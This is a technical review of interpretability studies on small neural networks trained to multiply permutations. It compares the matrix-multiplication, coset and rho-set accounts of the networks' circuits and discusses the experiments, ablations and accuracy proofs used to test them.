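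In the 50 extra S5 networks, the sign and standard representations were the most common, and most networks used exactly two irreps. The sign twist of the standard representation and the two 5-dimensional irreps were less common, at roughly equal rates, and the 6-dimensional irrep never appeared.

The order in which networks learned the representations also varied. Networks trained on S5 almost always learned the sign representation first. The network described above learned it after about 250 passes through the training data, and the standard representation after about 50,000. Even networks too small to learn the whole task learned the sign representation early, and some small networks that did learn the task lost it late in training while learning a larger irrep. But networks didn't always learn lower-dimensional irreps first. One A5 network learned the 5-dimensional irrep before either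 3-dimensional one, and one S6 network learned four 5-dimensional irreps and never the sign representation.

Chughtai and colleagues had expected the S5 networks to use irreps of dimension at most 4, the smallest dimension of a faithful irrep, and to choose between the two 4-dimensional ones at random. Instead, many networks used 5-dimensional irreps, and the standard representation was more common than its sign twist. They found the second result odd because the twist performs better for a given weight norm. The twist also does better in the margin argument, at least for quadratic networks, where its smallest lead per unit of cubed norm is 0.375, compared with 0.25 for the standard representation. However, giving 6% of the cubed norm to sign neurons raises the standard representation's figure to 0.353, so a network that already has sign neurons gains little from choosing the twist. *Towards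 a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* offers another explanation, that the circuit it describes needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation but 100 for the twist.

The number of irreps also depends on the architecture. The modular addition networks of Morwani and colleagues, which had no separate embedding layer, used every frequency. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that splitting the weights into an embedding and a linear layer favors fewer irreps. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that networks used fewer frequencies when they had either a trainable embedding or more hidden layers. They also proved that a few frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin. For addition modulo 113, if a network sums the cosines of eight random frequencies,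 their bound gives at least a 90% chance that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than 20% of the correct logit.

Whether such networks count as similar depends on how abstractly we describe them. Other researchers had found two apparently different circuits for modular addition, the clock and the pizza, which seemed to count against even weak universality. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a 2025 paper on the same two circuits, also concludes that universality may hold. McCracken and colleagues leave universality for group operations other than modular addition as a conjecture to test.

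### How would ReLU neurons multiply?

With squared activations, the second step needs only the difference of squares from the maximum-margin construction. Chughtai and colleagues trained ReLU networks, however, and worked out the multiplication in full only for the sign representation. If s and t are the signs of a and b, four neurons are enough:

max(0, s + t) + max(0, −s − t) − max(0, s − t) − max(0, t − s) = 2st.

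(The paper prints plus signs throughout, which would give the same total for every input. The minus signs come from the output weights.)

This works because s and t are always 1 or −1. For other numbers, the result has the right sign, but its size is twice the smaller of |s| and |t| instead of twice their product. Chughtai and colleagues also give a four-neuron formula for matrix entries that are 0, 1 or −1, but it requires subtracting 1 inside each ReLU. Their hidden layer has no bias, and the S5 network's input embeddings contain almost nothing besides the sign and standard representations, so that constant has no obvious source.

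The S5 network also has too few neurons to multiply matrices this way. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 products of entries, or 256 neurons at four per product, but the network has only 119 standard neurons. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that networks use a more efficient method such as Strassen's, but applying Strassen's method twice still takes 49 products, or 196 neurons. They say only that they expect larger matrices to work much like the sign representation.

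*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* accepts that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, but objects that the matrix-multiplication account treats the ReLU computations as a black box. Stander and colleagues looked for matrix multiplication in the same kind of network and found none beyond the sign representation.

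## The view that trained networks track cosets

Stander and colleagues retrained the ReLU network on S5 and S6 and at first found, as Chughtai and colleagues had, that its activations concentrate on a few irreps. They changed their interpretation after examining individual neurons' inputs to the ReLU. In one S5 neuron, the contribution from the left-hand permutation took only a few distinct values and was nearly the same for permutations in the same coset of a 20-element subgroup. Almost every other neuron showed the same pattern for some subgroup. They concluded that each neuron tests whether the product ab is in a particular coset, and that the output layer combines these tests to find ab.

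### The sign circuit

The simplest test uses the subgroup of even permutations. It has two cosets, the even permutations and the odd ones. Write sgn for the sign representation, and take a neuron with u(a) = sgn(a) and v(b) = −sgn(b):

- if a and b are both even or both odd, the sum is 0 and the neuron is silent;
- if a is even and b is odd, the sum is 2 and the neuron fires;
- if a is odd and b is even, the sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

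(The paper's text has the last two cases the wrong way round, but its diagram is correct.)

This neuron fires only when ab is odd, but ab is even in just two of the three cases where it doesn't fire. A second neuron with both signs reversed fires in the third case, so the two neurons' outputs sum to 2 when ab is odd and 0 when ab is even. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons.

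The two accounts agree about this circuit. The sign representation's matrices are single numbers, and the pair of neurons computes 1 − sgn(a)sgn(b), which contains the product of the matrices for a and b.

### The general circuit

The subgroup of even permutations is a special case because the cosets of a and b always determine the coset of ab. With five or more objects, the only other subgroups with this property are the whole group and the subgroup containing only the identity. The other neurons therefore use a pair of conjugate subgroups, H and K = g⁻¹Hg, which share the coset Hg = gK.

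In such a neuron, u is constant on each right coset of H and v is constant on each left coset of K. Each right coset Hx has exactly one partner among the left cosets of K, x⁻¹gK. If a is in Hx, then ab is in the shared coset exactly when b is in x⁻¹gK. Since u and v take opposite values on partner cosets, and u takes a different value on each right coset, u(a) + v(b) is zero exactly when ab is in the shared coset.

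The example in the paper is a neuron for S5. H contains the permutations that leave object 1 in place, and K contains those that leave object 5 in place. The right coset of H that contains a depends on which object a sends to place 1. The left coset of K that contains b depends on where b sends object 5. The shared coset contains the 24 permutations that send object 5 to place 1. The neuron's weights are:

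| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u(a), if a sends object k to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| v(b), if b sends object 5 to place k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In the product ab, b acts first and puts object 5 in some place k. Then a moves whatever is in place k. Object 5 ends up in place 1 only if k is the place that a empties into place 1, and in that case the two weights cancel. Four products show what the neuron does:

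| a | b | u(a) | v(b) | Sum | Output | ab | Where ab sends object 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (12) | (25) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | (125) | place 1 |
| (14) | (45) | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | (145) | place 1 |
| (12) | (45) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | (12)(45) | place 4 |
| (14) | (25) | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | (14)(25) | place 2 |

In the last row the neuron outputs zero even though ab is outside the shared coset, because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Of the 25 equally common combinations of cosets, five give a sum of zero, ten a positive sum and ten a negative one. The neuron therefore fires on 40% of inputs, and when it doesn't fire, ab is in the shared coset only a third of the time.

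As in the sign circuit, a neuron with both signs reversed fires on the missing cases. The pair outputs the absolute value of u(a) + v(b), which is zero only on the shared coset but still varies between 2 and 8 elsewhere. According to Stander and colleagues, the networks make up for what a single ReLU loses by using extra neurons for the same pair of subgroups, with different values assigned to the cosets.

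### From coset tests to the answer

S5 has 25 shared cosets of this kind, one for each choice of an object and a place. When a neuron fires, ab does not send the neuron's object to the neuron's place, so the output weights can lower the logits of the 24 permutations that do send it there.

This process never lowers the logit of the right answer, ab, because the neurons for the cosets containing ab are inactive. Any other candidate sends at least two objects to different places than ab does, so its logit is lowered at least twice, and ab ends up with the highest logit. Stander and colleagues report that the output weights of the trained networks follow this scheme almost exactly.

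The scheme uses two neurons for each coset, so it needs 50 neurons. The S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues has 119 standard neurons, which is more than enough for this scheme but too few for the matrix multiplication they suggested.

Stander and colleagues state that a network with enough neurons can solve the whole task using any subgroup except the even permutations. Every network had at least a few neurons for the subgroups that fix one object, and a network that relied mainly on one kind of subgroup usually relied on these. Many networks used several kinds, with only one or two neurons for some of them. Some S6 networks used a kind of subgroup found only in S6, which has the same structure as S5 but fixes none of the six objects.

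Constant values on cosets do not guarantee correct answers. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* proves that the scheme reaches perfect accuracy under further conditions. For example, each neuron's output weights must be equal for all permutations outside its shared coset and lower for all those inside, and the output layer must have no bias. The paper notes that Stander and colleagues did not examine how well their networks meet these conditions. It also finds that the output bias, which the coset description omits, is large in practice.

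### Measuring coset concentration

To test whether the pattern is general, Stander and colleagues defined a score for a function f on the group and a subgroup H:

C(f, H) = (sum over the cosets of H of the variance of f within the coset) / (variance of f over the whole group).

The score is 0 if f is constant on every coset. Because the numerator is a sum, not an average, a function unrelated to H scores close to the number of cosets. The subgroup that fixes one object has five cosets, so a score of 1 means the cosets explain 80% of the variance.

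They calculated the score for every subgroup of S5 (156) and S6 (1,455) and took the lowest. The search must exclude the subgroup containing only the identity, because its cosets each have one element, so every function is constant on them. The whole group has a single coset and always scores 1. If a neuron's minimum is below 1, then some smaller subgroup describes its values better than the whole group does.

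The neuron the researchers noticed first shows how the pattern develops. After 100,000 training steps, its score for the 20-element subgroup was 2.96. Since that subgroup has six cosets, this means the cosets explained about half of the variance. After 130,000 steps, the score was below 0.00001. In the S5 network whose training they plot, the median score over all neurons fell abruptly from about 1 to almost zero as the loss on held-out pairs became small.

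Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5, with 128 hidden neurons each, and 100 networks on S6, with 256 each. Over 99.2% of all the neurons had a minimum score below 1, and most were below 0.000001. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* also finds the pattern in all of the S5 networks it examines. These results are strong evidence that neurons are constant on cosets, regardless of how the networks use them.

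### Removing neurons

Stander and colleagues then tested whether the networks' accuracy depends on these neurons by removing every neuron with a minimum score of 1 or more. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

This is a weak test, because such neurons make up less than 0.8% of the total. If the share is similar in S5 and S6, an S5 network lost about one neuron on average. Stricter thresholds are more informative:

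- At a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons, and at least three quarters of the networks kept 100% accuracy.
- At 10⁻⁷, the median network lost 42 neurons. Many networks then failed, but the median accuracy was still 100%.

Stander and colleagues also removed neurons in the opposite order, starting with those most nearly constant on cosets, and concluded that these contribute most to performance. The networks clearly need their coset neurons, but nearly all of their neurons are of this kind, so any account of how the networks multiply permutations would have to rely on these neurons.

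### Interventions on the circuit

Stander and colleagues put more weight on experiments that change the circuit, and say that these experiments are what made them confident in their account. They argue that several theories can fit the same observations, so a proposed mechanism should also predict what happens when someone interferes with it. The coset circuit gives clear predictions:

- Swapping the embeddings of a and b should ruin the network, because one side stores right cosets and the other stores left cosets.
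- Reversing the sign of u or v alone should also ruin it, because the values of partner cosets no longer cancel.
- Reversing both signs should do no harm, because a sum of zero stays zero.
- Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron then detects every product outside its coset instead of only some of them.
- Adding noise with a positive mean to the neurons' inputs should do more damage than noise with a negative mean, because it makes neurons fire when they should be silent.

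All of these predictions held. However, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* repeats the experiments on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so its networks can't contain a coset circuit. The results are averages over the networks:

| Change | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
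| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| swap the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| reverse the sign of u | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| reverse the sign of v | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| noise with mean 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
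| noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The modulo 53 networks trained for fewer steps, so their loss is higher before any intervention, but each intervention moves it in the same direction as in the other networks. Swapping the two embeddings ruins their performance even though a + b equals b + a, because the two inputs pass through different weights. The interventions could have refuted the coset account and did not, but they do not favor it over other accounts.

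The paper by Stander and colleagues is inconsistent about the size of the absolute-value effect. In the text, the new loss is about half the original, but in the table the two losses differ by a factor of about five million.

### The objections to matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues argue that the evidence for networks using matrix multiplication either fits the coset view equally well or does not replicate, and that some of their own findings fit only the coset view. Chughtai discussed the project with them, and Nanda told them not to hold back for fear of causing offense. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda do not appear to have published a reply.

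One objection is that coset tests also produce logits that look like characters. Take the subgroups that fix one object, and suppose all 25 tests are equally strong, so that a candidate c loses 1 for every object that it sends to a different place from ab. Its logit is then the number of objects on which c and ab agree, minus 5. The number of agreements equals the number of objects that abc⁻¹ fixes, which is the standard character of abc⁻¹ plus 1. The logit is therefore the standard character minus 4, even though no part of the network computes a trace.

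The same count for the 20-element subgroups gives the character of a 5-dimensional irrep plus 1. Stander and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but only for subgroups whose coset membership involves a single non-trivial irrep. For those subgroups, the objection succeeds, and character-like logits cannot be used to tell the two accounts apart.

Stander and colleagues found neither stored matrices nor matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation. They attribute the networks' concentration on particular irreps to cosets. In the S5 example, the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 sum to zero, so u lies entirely in the standard representation.

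This disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because a network of coset tests also computes the matrix of ab. Arranged in a grid with a row for each place and a column for each object, the 25 tests form the permutation matrix of ab, which splits into the standard and trivial representations. The network finds each entry by checking whether two positions match rather than by summing products of entries. This works because every row and column of a permutation matrix contains a single 1.

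In their main ablation, Chughtai and colleagues removed R(ab) from the hidden layer. This would also break a coset circuit, because whether ab is in a given coset depends only on ab. Stander and colleagues did not repeat all the ablations in the earlier paper.

Coset concentration itself is a better argument for this view. A network could multiply matrices using neurons whose weights aren't constant on any cosets, and the matrix-multiplication account gives no reason to expect coset concentration in over 99% of neurons.

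The absolute-value result is less convincing, even apart from the modulo 53 networks. Stander and colleagues call it a strange property that matrix multiplication does not predict. But the sign multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues worked out uses pairs of neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Replacing each ReLU with the absolute value doubles the output of every such pair, which also lowers the loss of a network that is already accurate.

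A further objection is that the output weights have an average correlation of 0.814 for neurons that track the same coset, but only −0.002 for neurons that track different cosets of the same subgroup or its conjugates, about the same as for neurons in general (−0.003). Neurons for conjugate subgroups often share an irrep, so Stander and colleagues take these correlations to mean that the network's units are cosets rather than irreps.

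The high correlation within a coset fits the coset account, although it varies a lot between pairs (standard deviation 0.445). The near-zero correlation is consistent with matrix multiplication. Different entries of an irrep's matrix are orthogonal functions on the group, so neurons that contribute to different entries of R(ab) would also have uncorrelated output weights.

### Subgroups without matching irreps

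The remaining objection is that the two accounts cannot be equivalent, because subgroups and irreps do not match one to one. S5 has 156 subgroups and 7 irreps, S6 has 1,455 and 11, and S12 has over 10 billion and only 77.

These totals exaggerate the mismatch, since one circuit uses many conjugate subgroups together. But even if we count each conjugacy class of subgroups once and leave out the whole group and the trivial subgroup, S5 has 17 classes and only 6 non-trivial irreps.

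Stander and colleagues give the example of the ten-element subgroups of S5, each of which has the structure of a pentagon's symmetry group. Neurons for these subgroups used one 5-dimensional irrep in some runs and the other in different runs. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix-multiplication account would count these as two circuits even though they behave identically. The two sets of neurons track the same cosets, but their output weights belong to different irreps, so they cannot give the same logits.

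The mismatch also creates a problem for the coset account. For 14 of the 17 kinds of subgroup, coset membership involves more than one non-trivial irrep. A neuron could be constant on the cosets of such a subgroup and still mix several irreps, but in the trained networks the values on the cosets cancel out all but one. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain this, but suggest that margin maximization might be responsible.

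Morwani and colleagues' theorem supports that suggestion for quadratic networks, where every neuron of a maximum-margin network uses a single irrep. But the theorem does not predict the cosets, because it allows any vectors x, y and z in a rank-one neuron, and for most choices the neuron's weights are not constant on the cosets of any subgroup.

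## The view that representations and cosets describe the same neurons

A rank-one neuron has weights x·R(a)y, y·R(b)z and x·R(c)z, and under the margin theorem, x, y and z can point in any direction. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross worked out which directions appear in ReLU networks trained on S5. The vectors x and −z come from a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute. In many networks, all the neurons for an irrep share one y. Each of these neurons uses a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed.

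### The circuit for S5

The standard representation of S5 acts on the four-dimensional space of lists of five numbers that sum to zero. Let x₁ be the list (4/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5), and let x₂ to x₅ be the same list with the 4/5 in positions 2 to 5. A permutation that sends 1 to 3 turns x₁ into x₃, so the representation permutes these five vectors, which makes them a ρ-set. In networks trained on S4 and A5, Wu and colleagues found ρ-sets in three dimensions that form the corners of a tetrahedron and an icosahedron.

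Let x and x′ be two members of a ρ-set, possibly the same one, and let y be a fixed vector. The neuron for this pair has weights

- u(a) = x·R(a)y,
- v(b) = −y·R(b)x′,
- w(c) = −x·R(c)x′.

This is the rank-one form with z = −x′. A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair, so the five vectors give 25 neurons. Trained networks often have several neurons for the same pair, but the total strength of a pair's neurons is about equal for all pairs.

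The coset neuron in Stander and colleagues' example is one of these. Take x = x₁, x′ = x₅ and y = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). If a sends object k to place 1, then u(a) is the kth entry of y. If b sends object 5 to place k, then v(b) is minus the kth entry. These values match their example exactly. The circuit also specifies the output weights, which the coset account mostly does not. The weights are −4/5 for the 24 permutations that send object 5 to place 1, and 1/5 for all the others.

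To find this structure, Wu and colleagues first fitted a coefficient matrix to each of a neuron's three weight vectors. All three matrices were close to rank one, and the output matrix was nearly proportional to the product of the input matrices. The researchers then extracted the vectors x and z from many neurons and clustered them. The clusters were tight, and the irrep's matrices permuted their centers.

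### Why the right answer gets the highest logit

The circuit's logit for c is

−Σ x·R(c)x′ · max(0, x·R(a)y − y·R(b)x′),

summed over all pairs x, x′. Now replace x with R(a)x and x′ with R(b⁻¹)x′. Because the matrices permute the ρ-set, this only changes the order of the terms. The matrices are orthogonal, so R(a)x·R(a)y = x·y, and the logit becomes

−Σ x·R(g)x′ · max(0, y·(x − x′)), with g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹.

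The inputs now appear only through g, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. So a circuit that is correct for one input pair is correct for every pair, with the same margin. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. The change of variables works only if the circuit includes every pair and uses the same y for all of them.

For the five vectors of S5, we can calculate the sum explicitly. Write y(k) for the kth entry of y. Up to a constant, the logit is

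−½ Σ |y(g(k)) − y(k)|, summed over the five places k.

This is zero when g is the identity and negative for every other g, provided the entries of y are all different. With y = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) and the constant included, the right answer has a logit of 8. The wrong answers have logits ranging from 6, when g swaps two neighboring places, down to −4.

Wu and colleagues prove that the identity gives the highest logit for any irrep that remains when we remove only trivial parts from a permutation representation. They have no general proof for other irreps, but bi-equivariance lets them check a given circuit with a single input pair.

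The sign representation has a simpler circuit. Two neurons compute |sgn(a) − sgn(b)|, and the output bias supplies an extra sgn(c), which gives

sgn(c)(1 − |sgn(a) − sgn(b)|) = sgn(a)sgn(b)sgn(c).

This explains the large output bias.

### Where the cosets come from

The stabilizer of a vector x is the subgroup of elements h with R(h)x = x. For any such h,

u(ha) = x·R(h)R(a)y = R(h⁻¹)x·R(a)y = x·R(a)y = u(a).

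So u is constant on the right cosets of the stabilizer of x, and v is constant on the left cosets of the stabilizer of x′. The two stabilizers are conjugate because some group element carries x′ to x. The stabilizer of x₁, for example, is the subgroup of 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place.

The cancellation in the coset account also follows, because

u(a) + v(b) = y·(R(a⁻¹)x − R(b)x′).

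This is zero whenever R(ab)x′ = x, and the elements that carry x′ to x are exactly the shared coset of the two stabilizers.

Wu and colleagues prove the converse for any single weight vector. If the vector uses a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of a nontrivial subgroup, it must come from a ρ-set. Neither property is enough alone. The standard character of S5 uses one irrep, but it takes its largest value only at the identity, so it is not constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. A function that is constant on cosets can mix several irreps. The ρ-set account adds a description of how u, v and w fit together within a neuron, and how the neurons fit together in a circuit.

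Stabilizer cosets also appear in recurrent networks. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports them in the internal states of networks that track a running product in A5 or S5.

In addition modulo a prime, only the identity leaves a nonzero vector in place, so a ρ-set gives no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues describe the neurons for this operation with "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that are close together on the neuron's circle. A neuron is constant on true cosets only when its frequency and the modulus have a common factor.

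The size of the ρ-set determines how many neurons a complete circuit needs:

| Irrep of S5 | Vectors in the smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| standard, dimension 4 | 5 | 25 |
| one 5-dimensional irrep | 6 | 36 |
| the other 5-dimensional irrep | 10 | 100 |
| sign twist of standard, dimension 4 | 10 | 100 |
| dimension 6 | 20 | 400 |

(The paper lists 12 vectors for the second 5-dimensional irrep, but it also gives a stabilizer of 12 elements, which means that there are 120/12 = 10 vectors.)

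Wu and colleagues argue that these sizes explain how often networks learn each irrep. The sizes are consistent with two results from the networks of Chughtai and colleagues. The standard representation was the most common, and the 6-dimensional irrep, whose circuit would not fit in 128 neurons, was absent. But the sizes do not explain why the other three irreps were about equally common, even though one needs only about a third as many neurons as the other two.

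### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The interventions of Stander and colleagues gave similar results on networks that could not contain a coset circuit, so Wu and colleagues used a stricter test called a compact proof. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong. A good explanation should make the program faster than trying every input, while keeping the bound close to the true accuracy.

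The program works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation, which assigns each neuron an irrep and vectors, to build an idealized network made of exact ρ-set circuits.
2. Run the idealized network on one input pair to find its margin. Bi-equivariance guarantees the same margin for every other pair.
3. For each input pair, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
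4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

For a network with m neurons, testing every input takes time proportional to m|G|³, because it requires computing |G| logits for each of the |G|² pairs. The program takes time proportional to m|G|².

The researchers trained 100 networks on S5, each with 128 neurons, using 40% of the multiplication table. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. On average, it took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input. These times exclude the search for the explanation. The clustering was unreliable, so the researchers ran it several times on each network and kept the result with the best guarantee. Choosing the best result does not weaken the guarantees, because each one holds regardless of how the explanation was found.

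They also wrote a program based on the coset account. It builds an idealized network by averaging each neuron's weights over cosets. The accuracy it could guarantee was 0% for every network. The idealized networks had positive margins, but their logits could differ from the real ones by much more than those margins. Retraining without the output bias did not help. This result is only weak evidence against the coset account because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a better program might prove a higher accuracy from the same explanation. They do not describe a similar program for the matrix-multiplication account.

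### The networks that the circuit does not explain

The guarantee averaged 50.4% over all 100 networks. It averaged 91.7% over the 55 that fit the ρ-set account on inspection, so the average for the other 45 was close to zero. Wu and colleagues found two kinds of deviation from the account in those 45.

In some networks, y varies from pair to pair, so the change of variables fails. These networks tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, and the researchers suspect that they converged to a poor local minimum. Even in these networks, the values of y all lie in a single plane.

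Other networks lack neurons for some of the pairs. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with a sample of its terms, as ReLU networks do in modular addition. There, a single sum over phases is enough. It gives logits proportional to

|cos(πζ(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πζ(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor depends on a − b and is close to zero for some inputs, so the network needs several frequencies.

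Deviations were about as common in S4 (48 of 100 networks) as in S5, and much more common in A5 (78 of 100). Missing pairs in particular were much more common in S4 and A5 than in S5. The A5 networks had 256 neurons, but the extra width made little difference.

The evidence for the form of individual neurons is stronger. Wu and colleagues found the same alignment between the coefficient matrices in every group they examined. In the S5 networks that fit the account, replacing all the weights with idealized ones lowered the loss every time, so the small departures from the ρ-set circuit were making those networks worse rather than contributing something useful that the account misses.

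### What the margin leaves free in a quadratic network

Each ρ-set neuron has the rank-one form that a maximum-margin network requires. To see whether the margin also explains the ρ-sets, we calculated what the same circuit does with squared activations. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Morwani and colleagues make this comparison.

The neuron for x and x′ now contributes

−(x·R(a)y − y·R(b)x′)² · x·R(c)x′.

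The vectors of a ρ-set add up to zero, because every matrix of the irrep leaves their sum unchanged and a non-trivial irrep fixes no other vector. Summing over x′ therefore removes the term with (x·R(a)y)², and summing over x removes the other square. Adding a partner for each neuron, with the signs of v and w reversed, would cancel the squares pair by pair and double the output. Either way, only the cross terms remain. After the same change of variables, they are

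2 Σ (x·y)(x′·y)(x·R(g)x′).

The sum of (x·y)x over the ρ-set is a multiple of y, again because the set is symmetric under the irrep. The circuit's logit is therefore proportional to

y·R(g)y, with g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹.

For S5, this equals the squared length of y minus ½Σ(y(g(k)) − y(k))². The ReLU circuit has the same formula with absolute values in place of squares.

If d circuits have orthogonal vectors y of equal length, the sum of y·R(g)y over these vectors is proportional to the trace of R(g), which is the character χ(g). Since g is conjugate to the inverse of abc⁻¹ and the irrep is real, this equals χ(abc⁻¹), as the margin solution requires. If each y is also as long as the vectors in the ρ-set, every neuron has the best possible score. A maximum-margin network can therefore consist of ρ-set circuits. For the standard representation of S5, this takes 4 × 25 = 100 neurons, compared with 128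 in the construction of Morwani and colleagues.

However, maximizing the margin does not require ρ-sets. We can instead let x, y and z run independently over three sets of d perpendicular unit vectors and give each neuron its cancelling partner. The cross terms again add up to the character for any rotation of the three sets, and the network has the same logits and L2,3 norm as the one with ρ-sets. But u is constant on the right cosets of a subgroup only if the whole subgroup fixes x, and on its left cosets only if the whole subgroup fixes y. For the standard representation, only the identity fixes a typical vector, so most rotations give a network with no coset concentration. The margin of quadratic networks therefore cannot explain the cosets.

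Margin maximization also doesn't explain why many trained networks have a single y. In a maximum-margin quadratic network, the vectors y for each irrep must span its whole space. A quadratic circuit for the standard representation of S5 with only one y has at most a fifth of the standard character's margin at the same norm, because swaps of neighboring places change y·R(g)y by at most 10%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that y is constant because this gives every input the same margin, as a maximum-margin network must. But several complete circuits, each with its own y, would also give every input the same margin.

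### What changes with a ReLU

The absolute-value intervention shows what the ReLU contributes. Wu and colleagues write

max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2.

In a complete ρ-set circuit, the t/2 terms cancel because the vectors sum to zero. Only |t|/2 affects the logits, so replacing the ReLU with the absolute value doubles them. The sign circuit still favors the right parity, although its output does not simply double because its bias stays the same.

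Doubling the gaps between logits roughly squares a small loss. Stander and colleagues list an original loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in their table. Its square is 4 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the loss they list for the absolute value. This estimate is still far closer to their table than to the halving they describe in the text.

The absolute value also makes the choice of directions matter. With squares, the sum over x depends only on how the squared lengths are spread over the different directions, so a ρ-set does no better than evenly spread vectors, but with ReLUs it does better. We compared two networks for the standard representation of S5 with the same L2 norm, which is the matched norm for ReLU networks. In one, x and −z come from the five vectors, and y takes every ordering of (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). In the other, all three vectors are spread evenly over all directions. Both give the standard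 character, but the network with the ρ-set gives it more strongly, which makes its margin 72% larger. This is a reason to expect ρ-sets in ReLU networks that does not apply to quadratic networks, though it does not prove that ρ-sets are the best choice.

The same kind of calculation shows that a ReLU network can achieve a larger smallest lead with two choices of y than with one. Moving half of the network's squared norm from y = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) to a second complete circuit with y = (4, −2, 2, −4, 0) raises the smallest lead from 2 to 3 over odd permutations and from 4 to 5 over even permutations. The two circuits need only 50 neurons.

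The embedding layer may explain the single y. Weight decay penalizes the embedding and the linear layer separately, which favors a low-rank product of the two matrices. The first-input weights for an irrep span d dimensions with one y, but can span d² with many. Training ReLU networks without an embedding layer would test this.

### An older measurement

Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the variance of their standard neurons comes from R(a), R(b) and R(ab). We calculated the same shares for a neuron built from the five vectors with y = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4):

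| | R(a) | R(b) | R(ab) | unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| measured in the S5 network | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | about 12% |
| calculated for a ρ-set neuron | 38.8% | 38.8% | 11.8% | 10.6% |

The R(ab) share would be only about 4% for a rank-one ReLU neuron whose directions are unrelated to the five vectors. The network that Chughtai and colleagues used as evidence for matrix multiplication therefore very likely had ρ-set neurons.

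However, the network of Chughtai and colleagues probably had more than one y. The logits of a ρ-set circuit are not exactly a character, since they differ between swaps of near and distant places. In a circuit with five vectors and one y, the standard character can account for at most 57% of the logits' variance. In their network, it accounted for at least 79% of the variance that the sign character left unexplained. Several values of y would explain the higher figure, because the average of their contributions is closer to the character.

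### Testing the role of the activation

Measuring coset concentration in quadratic networks trained on S5 would help separate the effects of the margin from the effects of the activation function. Morwani and colleagues trained such networks but reported only how much of each neuron's weight lies in a single irrep. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* derives rank-one neurons for quadratic networks but does not measure coset concentration. It also proves that, for commutative groups, training from random weights spreads the neurons' phases evenly around the circle, which suggests that their directions do not cluster.

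If the ReLU causes the ρ-sets, the weights of quadratic neurons should use a single irrep but not be constant on cosets. If those weights are constant on cosets, the cause must be something other than the ReLU or the L2,3 margin. The comparison should use ReLU and quadratic networks with the same layers and weight penalty, since the embedding may also affect the directions.

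## The view that training dynamics select the representations

The margin theorems identify the network with the largest margin, but they don't show how training gets there from random weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* follows each neuron of a quadratic network from its random starting weights and works out where gradient flow takes it. The result is the kind of neuron that the margin theorem requires, with a single irrep and rank-one coefficient matrices, but it is derived without reference to a margin. On this view, networks contain irreps because individual neurons move toward them early in training, while the network's answers are still close to guesses.

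### Two stages of training

In this analysis, the vectors u, v and w of each neuron have length 1, and a separate positive number, the neuron's scale, multiplies its output. The network trains on the full multiplication table with the cross-entropy loss, in two stages:

- In the first stage, the scales stay fixed at a small value, and gradient flow moves u, v and w over the unit sphere.
- In the second stage, u, v and w stay fixed, and only the scales change.

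In the first stage, the small scales keep all logits near zero, so lowering the loss amounts to widening the gap between the correct answer's logit and the average of all the logits. Because this gap is a sum over neurons, each neuron evolves independently of the others.

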